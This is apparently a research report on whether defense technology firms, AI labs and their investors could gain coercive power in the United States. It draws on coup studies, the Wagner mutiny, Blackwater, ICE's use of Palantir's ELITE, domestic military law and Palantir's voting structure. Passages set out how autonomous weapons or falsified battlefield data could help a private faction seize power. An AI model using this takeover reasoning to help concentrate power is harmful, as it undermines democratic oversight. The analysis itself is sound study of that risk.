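Much of the information needed to settle this comparison is not public. The Air Force has not disclosed how many wingmen it ordered, and the split of missile purchases among the three firms remains open. No public count shows how many finished weapons are waiting at company sites, how many prototypes companies own, or how many of either carry live warheads. The Pentagon also keeps its inventories of AI systems secret. A company would have trouble hiding a large stockpile from a customer expecting delivery, but outsiders can only estimate the firms' stockpiles from their production plans.

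### Why weapons alone do not win a coup

Firepower rarely decides coups. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh assembled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. About half of all coup attempts fail. Singh treats coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do.

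Suppose an officer deciding whether to join a coup wants only to end up on the winning side. Staying loyal is safer if the officer thinks the plotters have a 40% chance of winning, and joining them is safer at 60%. But the real chance depends on other officers, who are making the same calculation. A rumor that raises everyone's estimate from 40% to 60% can decide the coup, even though it gives neither side more weapons.

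Singh sets this theory against two older ones. Edward Luttwak and others treated a coup as a battle that the more skillful side wins, while another school saw it as a kind of election among the armed forces. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, illustrates the difference with the Soviet coup of 1991. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded people that soldiers were abandoning the plotters. The plotters doubted that their troops would obey, so they called off their attack on parliament.

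Singh found that coup plotters do best when they seize the main broadcasting stations and announce that they have already won. Their chances also rise with their rank, because generals have the connections to shape what other officers believe. A company executive has no military rank and lacks even the soldiers a captain would command at the start of a coup.

Danny Orbach, a historian of failed coups in Germany and Japan, accepts Singh's general theory but thinks he dismisses ideology and civilians too quickly. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his study starts in 1950, which leaves out important European and Japanese coups. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win when the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt. The army regarded the emperor as divine, so support for the rebels collapsed. In Turkey in 2016, plotters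 captured a major television station and broadcast to the nation, largely in line with Singh's theory. President Erdoğan answered through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks.

These criticisms make a private coup in the United States look harder. American officers swear an oath to the Constitution, which gives them a reason to resist that doesn't depend on who they think will win. A company would also have to convince a public that has thousands of other news sources.

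Anyone plotting a coup would also face many separate armed organizations. The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied rulers who balance their armies with presidential guards and militarized police. According to a summary of the research by Hamilton College, where De Bruin teaches, such forces make coups less likely to succeed mainly by giving some soldiers reasons to resist. American police departments and state National Guards exist for other purposes, but plotters would still have to win them over or defeat them. However, De Bruin warns in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021) that having several forces makes a coup more likely to turn into civil war.

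Autonomous weapons would change part of this. Their operation doesn't depend on expectations about who will win, so a plotter who controlled enough of them would need to persuade fewer people. If the machines succeeded quickly and visibly, the remaining soldiers might also decide that resistance was hopeless.

Commanders increasingly use software such as Maven and Lattice to see where other units are and what they are doing. Anyone able to falsify that information in a crisis could influence the expectations that Singh considers decisive. On his theory, a company's control of information could therefore matter more than its stock of weapons. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this, and officers could still telephone each other.

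### The Wagner mutiny

Unlike American defense technology firms, the Wagner Group, the Russian private military company led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, had its own heavy weapons and experienced fighters who took his orders. When Wagner disarmed in July 2023, the Russian army collected tanks, artillery, rocket launchers, about 20,000 small arms and 2,500 tonnes of ammunition, according to a defense ministry statement reported in Euronews' *Wagner hands over arms, claims Russian Defence Ministry* (2023). The tanks included T-90s, among Russia's most modern.

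Wagner nevertheless depended on the Russian state. The Lieber Institute's *Putin Admits to Funding the Wagner Group* (2023) reports that President Vladimir Putin said the government had fully maintained the group, paying it more than 86 billion rubles, or nearly $1 billion, in the year to May 2023. Prigozhin's catering business earned another 80 billion rubles from feeding the army. Wagner also needed the army's ammunition, and Prigozhin complained for months that the generals were withholding it.

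On June 10, 2023, Russia's defense ministry ordered all volunteer formations to sign contracts with it by July 1, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, refused, but Putin backed the order. *Prigozhin's Mutiny by the Hour* (Pir-Budagyan, 2023) reconstructs what followed. At 9:49 p.m. on June 23, Prigozhin announced that 25,000 men were going to find out why there was lawlessness in Russia. By about 5:15 the next morning, Wagner fighters with tanks had surrounded the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, the main command center for the war in Ukraine.

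Another column drove toward Moscow. Journalists verified videos showing it in Yelets, about 250 miles from the capital, and some fighters apparently reached Kolomna, about 75 miles away. Wagner reportedly shot down six helicopters and a plane. At 7:25 p.m., less than 22 hours after the first call to march, Prigozhin announced that the columns were turning back. Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, had brokered a deal that let Prigozhin go there.

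Prigozhin's force was much smaller than he claimed. Only a minority of about 20,000 Wagner fighters joined him, according to The Loop's *The downfall of Prigozhin*. The National Interest's *Why Prigozhin Blinked* puts the northern column at around 5,000, or one fighter for every 2,600 people in Moscow. Russia's leaders could have left the city before the column arrived and called troops back from Ukraine.

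Prigozhin's plan had also leaked. He reportedly intended to capture the defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the army's chief, Valery Gerasimov, when they visited the south. The security service found out two days beforehand, so Prigozhin started early. American intelligence officials were already briefing their government on the preparations.

Most of the Russian army did nothing to stop the march, and Komin (2023), in *Who Was Prigozhin Counting On to Back His Failed Mutiny?*, thinks many officers sympathized with it. But no powerful group joined Wagner once Putin publicly backed the military leadership. Brian Klaas, a political scientist who has interviewed coup plotters in several countries, explains the failure much as Singh would. In *Why the Russian Coup Plot Failed* (The Garden of Forking Paths), he argues that people join a coup when it looks certain to succeed, and that this one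 never looked certain because no prominent figures defected. Other explanations for the retreat include defensive lines outside Moscow and reported threats against the families of Wagner's leaders.

Prigozhin may not have wanted to take over Russia. An analysis from CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, describes his march as an attempt to renegotiate a contract by force. If that is right, Wagner's retreat is weaker evidence of how a determined attempt to seize power would have ended.

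Wagner's mutiny gives mixed support to the view that governments control their contractors. Wagner lost its heavy weapons, and Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months after the mutiny. But paying Wagner did not enable the state to prevent the revolt, and the state's attempt to bring the company under control provoked it. Stopping payments takes weeks to hurt a company, while Wagner's column came within a few hours' drive of Moscow in a day. In the short run, the state's safety depended on whether its own forces would fight, and most of them waited.

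In 2018, about 500 Wagner mercenaries with tanks and artillery attacked a gas plant in Syria that some 30 American special operations troops were helping to defend. US warplanes arrived in waves and broke the assault, according to NDU Press (2019). Wagner later got most of the way to Moscow with similar equipment because few Russian units tried to stop it.

A column of machines would not need wages and would have no families to threaten, but it would still need fuel, ammunition and repairs. It might also have had a harder time in Rostov, where Komin suspects that a former general who had joined Wagner helped it take the headquarters without bloodshed. The general had a reputation with other officers that no drone would have. To hold Moscow, the machines would have had to police a city of 13 million people, which is much harder than driving there.

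### Blackwater

American private military companies have had armed employees but far less independence than Wagner. The best known, Blackwater, guarded US diplomats in Iraq under government contracts. Its guards worked in small teams, and the US military there had far greater numbers and firepower. The company had no tank force to challenge the army and no faction of officers ready to support it.

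Blackwater remained subordinate to the government, but its guards still abused their power. In 2007 they opened fire at a Baghdad intersection and killed more than a dozen civilians. An article from START, a research center at the University of Maryland, contrasts Wagner with more accountable companies and notes that government investigations followed the shooting. The State Department let Blackwater's main contract in Iraq expire in 2009, and an American jury convicted four of the guards in 2014. The government used its power to punish the company and its staff only after people had died.

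The prosecution relied partly on guards who testified against their colleagues. If autonomous weapons had done the shooting, investigators would have had to rely more on software records, which the manufacturer might control. With more automation, the government could keep full legal authority over a contractor but be less able to find out what happened.

Legal authority over contractors also includes the power to forgive them. In December 2020 President Trump pardoned all four guards.

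## The view that the firms strengthen whoever runs the executive branch

If the government controls its contractors, then so do the people who run it: the president, the president's appointees, and the heads of agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports immigrants. They already have soldiers, armed agents and legal authority. On this view, the danger is that defense technology firms will do exactly what these officials ask, and that the officials will then need fewer willing people to carry out an order.

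An agency that wants to arrest a thousand people a day has to find out where they live, check their legal status, compile a file on each and send officers to the right address. Clerks and investigators used to do most of the work before an arrest, and any of them could stall, leak the plan or resign. Software can now do much of the searching and sorting, so the agency's leaders depend on fewer people, though the arresting officers can still refuse. The software has this effect when it works as intended for its official user, even if no one has built a secret loyalty into it.

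A tech faction could benefit from this without owning any weapons. Its members could take government jobs, or win the favor of people who hold them, and so influence what the government buys and whom it investigates, arrests or attacks. But that influence would depend on the president, who can dismiss an appointee or stop listening to an adviser. An executive who fell out of favor would have no agents of their own to command.

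### People who move between the firms and the government

In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who advised another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), the Army's announcement of their unit, described them as part-time senior advisors who would help the Army adopt technology faster.

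The executives would not recuse themselves from business dealings with the Defense Department, according to Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). Army spokesman Steve Warren replied that the executives made no acquisition decisions and that the Army wanted competition among companies, not favoritism. The nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides Military.com interviewed strongly supported bringing technologists into uniform, but nearly all criticized how the Army did it.

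Three more executives joined the Army's Executive Innovation Corps in June 2026. According to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), the first group's advice had by then influenced the Army's basic strategies for autonomous systems and for defending against drones. The Army now says that members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* reports that a watchdog group, the Democracy Defenders Fund, has nonetheless asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

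A recusal rule is easier to apply to a contract than to a strategy. Sankar can leave the room when the Army discusses a Palantir contract, but advice to rely more on AI could help Palantir even if no one mentions the company. He reportedly holds more than $200 million in Palantir stock and options. Still, members of the detachment need to serve only 112 hours a year, and their role is to advise generals rather than command troops.

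Michael Obadal has a more powerful position as under secretary of the Army, its second-ranking civilian, who oversees its business operations and acquisition strategy. He spent nearly three decades in the Army before joining Anduril, where he became a senior director, and President Trump nominated him as under secretary in 2025. Obadal held between $250,000 and $500,000 of vested Anduril stock and unvested stock in the same range. Breaking Defense's *Army undersecretary nominee faces questions about financial ties to Anduril* (2025) reported that he at first planned to keep the vested stock, which he could not simply sell because Anduril is not publicly traded. He told senators that he would recuse himself from matters involving Anduril.

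Senator Elissa Slotkin pointed out that Anduril was deeply involved in the drones and other technology at the center of the Army's reorganization plan. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Obadal to sell his defense holdings and to stay out of matters involving his former employers and clients for four years. In August he promised to give up all his Anduril stock. The Senate then confirmed him 51 to 47, and he took office as Army under secretary on September 22, according to Minadeo (2025), in *Obadal steps into Army under secretary role, sheds Anduril stocks*.

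During Obadal's first year in office, the Army signed its agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion and picked the company to lead the data layer of its new command system. There is no public evidence that he took part in either decision. But *‘Noticeable shift in warfare’* (Simkins, October 2026) described him as central to the Army's acquisition changes. A general shift toward drones would also help Anduril, even if he never handled one of its contracts.

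Obadal also bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of stock in the rocket company SpaceX on the day it went public in June 2026. The Army told NOTUS that the purchase was well below the legal threshold for a conflict of interest and that Obadal had not dealt with the company (*An Army Under Secretary Purchased Stock in a Major Defense Contractor*). SpaceX has large Pentagon contracts but none with the Army. A spokesman for the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that officials should not have money in companies that do business with their agency.

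Investors also have a formal advisory role. In the summer of 2026, defense secretary Pete Hegseth named 15 people to the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's leaders on strategy and on modernizing the armed forces but does not award contracts. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, lists as members Marc Andreessen, an early investor in Anduril, and Blake Masters, a former executive at Peter Thiel's private investment organization. Another member, Theo Wold, is a senior counselor at Palantir, according to Responsible Statecraft.

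The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found further ties at the top of the government. Deputy defense secretary Steve Feinberg co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, used to be an executive at the defense AI firm Scale AI. The president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner at 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in Reflection AI, which signed an agreement in the spring of 2026 to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

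These ties show that technology investors and executives have unusually good access to the people who direct American forces, but not that the executives can direct those forces themselves. The access can also benefit the president, because an executive who values a government post, or whose company needs government contracts, has a reason not to refuse the president's requests.

### Lobbying and donations

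Defense technology firms still spend less on lobbying than the largest prime contractors. Toh and Ayoub report that Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million in 2025 and RTX $10.6 million, both slightly less than in 2020. Palantir spent $4.4 million, about double its 2020 figure, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, about triple.

The newer firms spend more on lobbying relative to their size. For every $100 of defense revenue in fiscal 2025, Palantir spent about 49 cents on lobbying, Anduril about 19 cents and Lockheed about 1.5 cents. The comparison is rough, because Palantir also lobbies for its business with civilian agencies, and a small company can need nearly as many lobbyists as a large one to follow the same bills.

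The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists studied nine AI firms with Pentagon ties and found that their spending on defense lobbying grew from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Donations from the firms and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60% between 2022 and 2024. Part of that increase may reflect the 2024 presidential election, since political giving usually rises in such years.

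In August 2025, AI investors and companies created Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates who want to slow the deployment of AI. Its backers include Andreessen, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Toh and Ayoub compare it to the cryptocurrency industry's fund, Fairshake, which spent heavily against two prominent critics of the industry in the 2024 elections and then pressed for more favorable laws.

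Palantir's Alex Karp gave $1 million in late 2024 to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. *ICE’s Favorite Companies Pumped More Than $12 Million In Political Dollars* (Mollenkamp, 2026) traced that gift and others from ICE contractors ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Stephen Miller, the White House adviser who designed much of the administration's immigration policy, also held a substantial financial stake in Palantir, according to the American Immigration Council's *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir, a New AI System*.

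None of this proves that donations won any contracts. Palantir has worked for ICE since Barack Obama's first term, long before Karp's gift. Lockheed's experience suggests that an established contractor can keep winning huge contracts while spending a tiny share of its revenue on lobbying.

### What Palantir's software does for immigration agents

Palantir already supplied a case management system for deportation work when ICE gave it $30 million in April 2025 to build a newer platform, ImmigrationOS. According to Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025), the prototype was meant to show ICE in nearly real time who was leaving the country on their own. The platform also combines large amounts of data and flags people who meet ICE's criteria. In an internal document published in 404 Media's *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database*, Palantir told its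 staff that it expanded its work after building a prototype with ICE in three weeks.

The tool most directly involved in arrests is ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting). It combines records from the Department of Homeland Security with addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services and other sources. FedScoop reported that it uses generative AI to pull addresses out of rap sheets and warrants, which officers would otherwise have to read themselves. According to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, officers then see a map of potential targets, a dossier on each person and a confidence score for the person's current address. The officers decide where to go and whom to arrest.

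Deportation officers got ELITE on their phones during the winter of 2025–26, while ICE was adding more than 12,000 employees. Loftus interviewed five ICE officials for *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (2026), who said the app came standard on every deportation officer's phone. One officer hired during the surge said the app was among the first that new officers received, and that they could open it before their background checks were complete.

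ICE got the software and still hired thousands more officers, which partly contradicts the claim that software lets officials manage with fewer willing people. ELITE seems instead to have reduced the need for experience, because a new officer with the app can find leads that once required an investigator's knowledge of many separate databases. That still helps an agency's leaders, because they can replace officers who resign with recruits who have had less time to learn what the law allows.

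The arrest figures show some limits to what the executive branch can do with the firms' software. ICE arrested more than 51,000 people in July 2026, according to *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026). That is about 1,650 a day, a little over half of the 3,000 a day target Miller had publicly set. The software's contribution is hard to measure because there seems to be no public count of how many arrests began with a lead from ELITE.

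ICE is still expanding its use of Palantir's products. In August 2026, procurement records showed that it planned to pay the data broker LexisNexis millions of dollars more for information it could feed into a Palantir platform. In October, ICE canceled a $5 million to $10 million competition for a system that tracks the screening of visa holders and moved the system onto Palantir's Foundry. According to *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026), the agency's written justification gave no price, schedule or reason for choosing Palantir.

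Anduril's border towers save a different kind of labor, because Border Patrol agents no longer have to scan camera footage themselves. Each tower has cost the government just under $3 million. The towers give officials little power over people away from the border, but their Lattice software could also connect cameras and drones in a city.

### Lawsuits over arrests and data

An ICE officer identified only as "JB" described ELITE in a federal court in Oregon. Techdirt's *ICE Officers Admit To Arrest Quotas During Court Testimony* reported that the officer also testified that the team had been told verbally to aim for eight arrests a day, and that the Department of Homeland Security had repeatedly denied setting quotas. In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai issued a preliminary injunction. He found that ICE had probably made unlawful arrests in Oregon because its officers had not properly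 assessed whether people were likely to escape before the officers could get a warrant. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* recounts the judge's description of officers watching apartment complexes before dawn, scanning license plates and stopping vehicles in towns where they thought farmworkers lived.

A second case concerns data from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. California and other states sued in July 2025 to stop health officials from sharing the data with ICE. In December Judge Vince Chhabria allowed them to share addresses, birth dates and a few other details about immigrants without lawful status. In January 2026 health officials sent ICE data on millions of people, including many in the country legally, and a separate file on refugees in Minnesota that included US citizens. ICE gave Palantir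 the data on millions of people, according to court filings described in NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026).

Chhabria paused the sharing in May. In July health officials accidentally sent ICE the large file again, and ICE discovered that half a dozen of its users still had copies of the original. An ICE official told the court that the agency could not be sure it had found every version. Federal officials were asked how they knew that contractors had deleted the data, and they replied that they had shared it in a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was gone from the chat. Palantir said it had purged the data as the government instructed.

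According to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*, Chhabria ruled in September that ICE could not have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas. The court restrained the executive branch, but it learned of the violations largely because the government admitted them. Once agencies have copied and combined data, a judge has little chance of independently verifying that they have deleted it.

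### Palantir's account of its safeguards

In a March 2026 letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) denied that it was building a master database of Americans. It said that each customer's system was legally and technically separate, and that agencies could share data only under formal agreements and privacy law. It also denied helping to track protesters and said it had no contract with Customs and Border Protection, the agency that includes the Border Patrol.

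The letter describes ELITE as a way to find particular people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges. The data includes information that should stop an unlawful deportation, such as a court order letting someone stay. An audit log that nobody can erase records every use of the platform, so investigators can look for abuse.

404 Media reported, citing internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony, that ICE uses Palantir's ELITE tool to find places where many potential detainees live. Palantir denies that this is the tool's purpose. Both accounts could be accurate, because a map designed for finding individuals also shows where they are concentrated. Palantir's description of the tool's purpose doesn't establish how officers use it.

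EFF replied that obeying the law is not the same as respecting human rights. An audit log also works only if somebody with the power to act examines it. The log could expose an officer who looked up a former partner, for example, but it would be much less useful against a policy the agency's own leaders had ordered.

Outsiders have few ways to check how the government uses Palantir's ELITE tool. Loftus found that the government had never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for ELITE. The Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists the tool as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact," which exempts it from the extra safeguards for high-impact AI. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* reports that Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, has sued ICE for records about Palantir's tools.

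Some Palantir employees have been uneasy about the work. People familiar with the matter told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that staff had discussed whether to end the ImmigrationOS contract if ICE broke the law or violated the company's civil liberties principles. ICE had renewed the project that September. In November 2026 Karp said the immigration crackdown had gone too far, but only after Trump had admitted it, according to Raw Story's *CEO who powered ICE's technology now says Trump's deportations went too far* (2026).

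Palantir's letter defends serving governments of both parties regardless of their politics. This principle is reasonable for a contractor in a democracy, where voters and not companies should choose the government's policies. It also means that whoever wins the next election can use the company's tools. The Pentagon wants a similar assurance from frontier labs through "any lawful use" terms, which let the government use an AI model for any purpose the law permits.

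### When the military can act at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly authorized it. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. The act does not apply to the Coast Guard, to National Guard troops under a governor's command, or to ICE and the Border Patrol, which are civilian agencies. Those two agencies can buy the same drones and targeting software as the Army, because the act does not restrict the equipment used to enforce the law.

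Under the Posse Comitatus Act, courts generally distinguish between soldiers who search or arrest people and soldiers who help the police indirectly. Other laws allow the military to lend equipment to civilian agencies, train their officers and pass on information gathered during normal operations. The Army could therefore probably lend ICE a surveillance drone. If soldiers used Army software to choose people for ICE to arrest and then guided agents to them, a court might decide that the soldiers were enforcing the law themselves. Congress wrote the act with soldiers at polling places in mind, and no court appears to have decided how it applies to targeting software.

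In September 2025 a federal judge found that the Trump administration had broken the Posse Comitatus Act in Los Angeles, where troops sent during protests against immigration raids had helped with crowd control and traffic blockades. The government appealed, and a higher court put the judge's order on hold. Criminal prosecutions under the act are almost unknown. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, would have to bring them. An officer might still worry about being prosecuted under a later administration.

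The Insurrection Act, which Congress passed in stages between 1792 and 1871, is the main exception to this ban. It lets the president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection. The president can also send them without the state's consent if rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or if violence deprives people of constitutional rights that the state cannot or will not protect. The president must first issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse.

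Troops sent under the Insurrection Act can make arrests, and they could bring military drones and targeting software with them. The act does not define insurrection, limit how long troops may stay or require Congress to approve. Since 1827 the Supreme Court has largely let the president judge whether such an emergency exists. The Constitution still applies, so troops need the same legal grounds as police to search a home, and courts can review what they do.

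With autonomous systems, a president would need fewer soldiers to agree that an emergency was real. The Insurrection Act gives the president broad authority over the armed forces at home but gives none to the companies that supply them.

### Where the three views disagree

Obadal's career fits all three views. Someone worried about private armed power can see a company gaining an ally inside the Army. Someone who trusts the government can point to the stock he gave up and his promise to stay out of Anduril's affairs. On the executive-branch view, he is an appointee whom the president can dismiss. Knowing who can gain leverage over a defense technology firm would help decide between these readings. A frontier lab or investor might gain it through shares, board seats or software that the firm depends on. The government might gain it as a customer or part-owner, as with the stake of about 40%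 in Anduril's Maryland shipyard that Trump announced.

The views also differ on who controls weapons and software after delivery. If a company can still change or disable a system that the Army has accepted, possession protects the Army less than it appears to. If only the Army can do so, the company loses most of its control at delivery, and the officials in charge gain the system's capabilities. Palantir says its customers control their data, but that does not establish who can change the software.

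A dispute between a company and the government would test these claims. If a private group could gain real power this way, a supplier that the military cannot quickly replace should be able to refuse a demand and get its way. Those who think the government keeps control expect the supplier to back down or lose its place to a rival. On the executive-branch view, the president's wishes could also matter more than military need, so officials might punish a company for disloyalty even if its products worked well.

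All three views depend on whether the law binds people who have the means to ignore it. Rules on weapons, exports and contracts can stop a private group only if officials enforce them against companies they favor. The Posse Comitatus Act and court orders can limit officials only if the officials obey or someone can make them. In the Medicaid case, the judge stopped the sharing, but the government had already given ICE data on millions of people, and his order did not cover that data.

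## How an AI company or investor group could gain influence over a defense firm

An AI company or a group of investors can form lawful ties to a defense technology firm by buying its shares, having founders or investors in common with it, developing products with it, or supplying the AI model inside its software. A majority of shareholder votes is the strongest tie, because shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. An owner gains control of the firm's factories, engineers, code and contracts, but does not gain command over soldiers.

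### Voting control at Palantir

Nobody can buy control of Palantir on the stock market without its founders' cooperation. Class A shares, which make up most of its stock, have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. Class F shares have no fixed number of votes. For each shareholder ballot, Palantir gives them enough votes to bring the three founders, Alex Karp, Peter Thiel and Stephen Cohen, up to 49.999999% of the total.

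To reach that percentage, the founders need almost exactly as many votes as everyone else combined, so the Class F shares supply the difference. Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026) gave these figures for the election of directors in June:

Class F votes ≈ other shareholders' votes − founders' Class A and B votes

≈ 2,282 million − 1,016 million = 1,266 million

| Shares | Share of all stock | Share of votes |
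|---|---|---|
| Founders' Class A and B | 7.1% | 22.3% |
| Class F | 0.04% | 27.7% |
| Everyone else's | 92.9% | 50.0% |

Out of about 4.6 billion votes, the founders had 92 fewer than the other shareholders.

If a founder sells shares, the Class F votes increase to compensate. The founders keep this arrangement as long as they and certain affiliates together hold at least 100 million shares, options or similar securities, equal to about 4% of the stock. That minimum falls by about 57 million if Karp leaves the voting agreement and by about 31 million if Thiel leaves. If both left, Cohen could direct nearly half the votes while holding securities equal to about 0.5% of the stock.

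Any two founders who agree decide how the Class F shares are voted, and the third founder's shares under the agreement must be voted the same way. Thiel has kept some shares outside the agreement, which carry about 1.9% of the votes, and he can vote those as he likes. The founders don't have to work at Palantir to keep these rights, which could continue until all three have died. At the end of 2025, the founders were 58, 58 and 43 years old.

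A merger that changes control of Palantir needs 55% of the votes. The founders together hold just under half, so they can block a merger by voting together, but to approve one they need about a tenth of the other shareholders' votes. At Palantir's market value in the autumn of 2026, an outsider would have to pay roughly $400 billion to buy all the shares the founders do not own. That buyer could elect directors over the founders' opposition, by a margin of fewer than a hundred votes, but could not force a merger.

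Ordinary shareholders have little say over how customers use Palantir's products, because a proposal opposed by all three founders would need practically every other vote at a shareholder meeting to pass. For the June meeting, investors led by the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) proposed an independent report on how the company checks whether military customers use its products in ways that harm human rights. A group led by the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace asked for a broader human rights assessment. Palantir's board opposed both proposals.

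An AI lab that wanted to influence Palantir would therefore have to persuade at least two of its founders. A tech faction that included two of them would already have effective control of the company, but the company would still depend on its customers. In its annual report, Palantir warned investors that government agencies can end many of its contracts at short notice, bar it from new ones, and in some cases keep using its work without continuing to pay for its services. Deals worth more than $50 million between the founders and the company also need approval from an independent committee or two-thirds of the votes.

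### Who controls Anduril and Shield AI

Anduril and Shield AI are private and do not publish how votes are divided among their shareholders. Anduril's five founders were all still with the company in April 2026, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. Brian Schimpf was chief executive and Trae Stephens was executive chairman. Their jobs give them day-to-day control, but other shareholders might be able to replace them, depending on how the company has divided its votes and board seats.

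Anduril raised $5 billion at a valuation of $61 billion in May 2026, in a round led jointly by the venture capital firms Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026). If the valuation included the new money, the round's investors together got about 8% of the company. Investors in private companies often also negotiate for board seats, regular financial information or a veto over a sale, which can give them more influence than their stake alone would.

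Anduril would have to disclose much more if it went public. Its chief business officer, Matt Steckman, hopes it will go public within two years, but it had not filed for an offering by mid-November, according to *Anduril says Wall Street is next* (Salley, 2026). The founders could create shares with extra votes before the offering, as Palantir's founders did.

The largest AI labs can raise enough money to buy a company of Anduril's size. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, according to Wiredesk's *Anthropic files confidential S-1 for IPO, plans super-voting shares to shield founders* (2026). That was more than Anduril's valuation at the time. Labs need most of their money for computing, but a lab could also pay with its own shares. In either case, Anduril's owners would have to agree to sell.

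If an AI lab bought a defense firm, the lab's shareholders would not necessarily control the firm. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for a public offering creates five classes of common stock and puts only one on sale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns only about 2% of the company but was due to receive extra votes along with the other founders. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has the right to appoint most of the directors. Someone trying to use Anthropic to control a weapons maker would need the cooperation of the directors the trust appoints.

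In 2025 Shield AI sold stakes to two other arms makers, L3Harris of the United States and Hanwha Aerospace of South Korea. In November 2026 it set out to raise $2.5 billion at a valuation of $28.8 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the new investors would own about 9% of the company. It is unclear from these deals who could outvote the founders.

The clearest case of an AI developer buying into a military supplier is Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI in 2025. Scale prepares training data for AI systems, and the Army had spent more than $100 million on its services since 2021, Toh and Ayoub report. Meta's shares carried no votes, so the purchase did not give it the power to choose Scale's directors or run its Army work. But Meta also hired Scale's chief executive to lead its main AI lab.

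### Founders and investors in common

A small group of people connects the main defense technology firms. Thiel chairs Palantir and is a partner at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invested early in Anduril. Stephens, Anduril's executive chairman, is also a partner there. Joe Lonsdale, who helped found Palantir and now runs the venture firm 8VC, also invested early in Anduril. Alexander Moore, a partner at 8VC, is one of Palantir's four independent directors and sits on the committee that reviews deals between the company and its insiders.

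LittleSis, a volunteer-run database of business and political connections, lists Founders Fund, 8VC, Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive Capital among Anduril's owners, but does not show how large their stakes are. Three of these firms have also invested in frontier AI labs. Founders Fund has backed Anthropic and was an early investor in SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Thrive led OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in 2024. 8VC is relevant mainly as a link between Palantir and Anduril.

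These ties make it easier to share information, recruit staff and arrange partnerships. An investor who knows the heads of both an AI lab and a weapons company can quickly arrange a meeting between them. If the two companies later needed to act together in a political crisis, their leaders would already know whom to contact and might trust one another.

Sharing an investor does not put two companies under common control. Andreessen Horowitz owns part of both Anduril and Shield AI, which are competing to supply software for the Air Force's drone wingmen. The venture firm could profit whichever company won, but each company's managers still want to beat the other. A company's shareholders could sue a director who used its secrets to help another company. The Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, also generally bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two large competing corporations.

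Defense startups have become less dependent on a few Silicon Valley funds as investment has grown. Venture capital investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to figures cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment arm, remains the largest funder of the leading private companies. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, has expanded its defense investments, and the large prime contractors also invest in startups. A faction that wanted to use these companies against the government would have to deal with co-investors that depend on government business, and in some cases with In-Q-Tel.

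### Joint products

A partnership can give an AI company access to military data and customers without buying a stake in the defense firm. In December 2024 OpenAI and Anduril agreed to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's systems for defending against drones. The models were meant to help operators interpret incoming data faster, and the companies planned to train them on Anduril's records of drone threats. In the announcement, the companies gave no price and mentioned no investment in each other. OpenAI stressed that the work was defensive.

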